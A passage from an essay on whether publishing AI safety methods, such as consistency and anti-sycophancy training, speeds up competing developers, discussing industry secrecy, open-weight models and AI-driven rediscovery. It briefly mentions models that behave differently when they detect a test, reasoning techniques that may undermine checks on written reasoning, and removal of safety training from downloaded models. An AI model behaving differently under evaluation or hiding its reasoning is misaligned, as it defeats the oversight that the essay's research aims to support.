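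Self-driving cars offer a precedent. In interviews for a 2025 study that the post describes, people in that industry said companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. But in March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new AI capabilities. It doesn't appear to cover remedies, so a company could keep a good consistency method private without breaking the agreement.

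Secrecy continued in 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a September press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth," which lets it reason outside the usual sequence of steps. People who study whether a model's written reasoning matches its answers would want to know about such a change early, but many must have learned of it from the news.

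Secrecy hides which methods AI companies are working on, so outsiders can make two mistakes. They may spend a year on a method that three companies already use, which wastes their time but does little harm. Or they may leave a problem alone because they wrongly assume that companies are working on it. People who rely on the argument that developers would build a method anyway risk making the second mistake.

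### Leaders and open-weight developers

A paper saves the most time for a developer that reads new papers promptly but would have been slow to find the method itself. That describes the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, better than the leading companies, which have larger research teams and more unpublished results. The leading companies also learn from each other without papers. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally," which may help companies located near one another. Developers in other countries hear less of this informal news.

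DeepSeek shows how well such a developer can do with public methods. Four months after o1 came out, DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, and published the method behind it. OpenAI's secrecy therefore kept the method from other developers for only a short time after o1's release, though OpenAI had presumably had it for longer. DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's reasoning, which gave other developers much of the ability without the cost of the original training.

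Open-weight models may also gain more from a paper on sycophancy. In Irpan and colleagues' tests, they improved much more than Gemini did at resisting users' wrong suggestions, although training against jailbreaks helped Gemini a great deal too. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can apply the method without waiting for the developer, as Han and colleagues did with models from Alibaba, Nvidia and OpenAI. A bank could make its own copy less sycophantic this way, but a user who wants a model without safety training can remove that training just as freely.

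Helping developers that are behind doesn't directly make the most capable AI arrive sooner. It could do so indirectly, if the leaders respond to closer competition by releasing models sooner or spending more. A consistency paper may therefore do more harm through competitive pressure on the leaders than through anything they learn from it. That pressure is probably slight if the method only removes flattery.

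### When AI does the rediscovering

AI systems now do a growing share of research, which could greatly shorten the time a method stays undiscovered. Suppose two companies each use a strong model to work on the same famous math problem, and both models solve it within weeks of each other. If one company kept its solution secret, the other company's solution would still soon be public.

The same may not happen with consistency methods. Many companies have reason to try a famous problem, and a computer can check a proof. But to find out whether a consistency method makes a model more honest, a researcher has to train the model, test it on questions it hasn't seen and decide what counts as honest. AI can already do much of the training and testing. It will probably rediscover methods that raise a score before it rediscovers methods whose benefit is hard to measure.

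AI can also shorten the time developers take to adopt a method from a paper, since an agent can read new work every morning and try the promising methods. If AI halves both this time and the time developers would take to find the method themselves, the expected lead from publishing also halves. But if adoption time falls from 20 months to two while discovery time falls from 24 months to 12, the lead grows from four months to ten, because adoption speeds up more than discovery.

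An AI agent also works only on the problems it is given. If no developer asks for a model that behaves the same whether or not it detects a test, faster research won't produce one. Lead times could shrink to weeks for better voting methods but stay long for the kinds of consistency that customers don't request.

A safety researcher with an unpublished method can use the same systems to estimate how long it would stay undiscovered. The researcher could describe the problem to several public models without the solution and ask each for ten approaches. If the method turns up in most of the lists, keeping it secret would do very little to delay developers. If it never turns up, that is weaker evidence that developers would miss it, because their internal models are stronger than the public ones. The researcher should use a system that doesn't keep the conversation, since the question may give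 the developer a hint.
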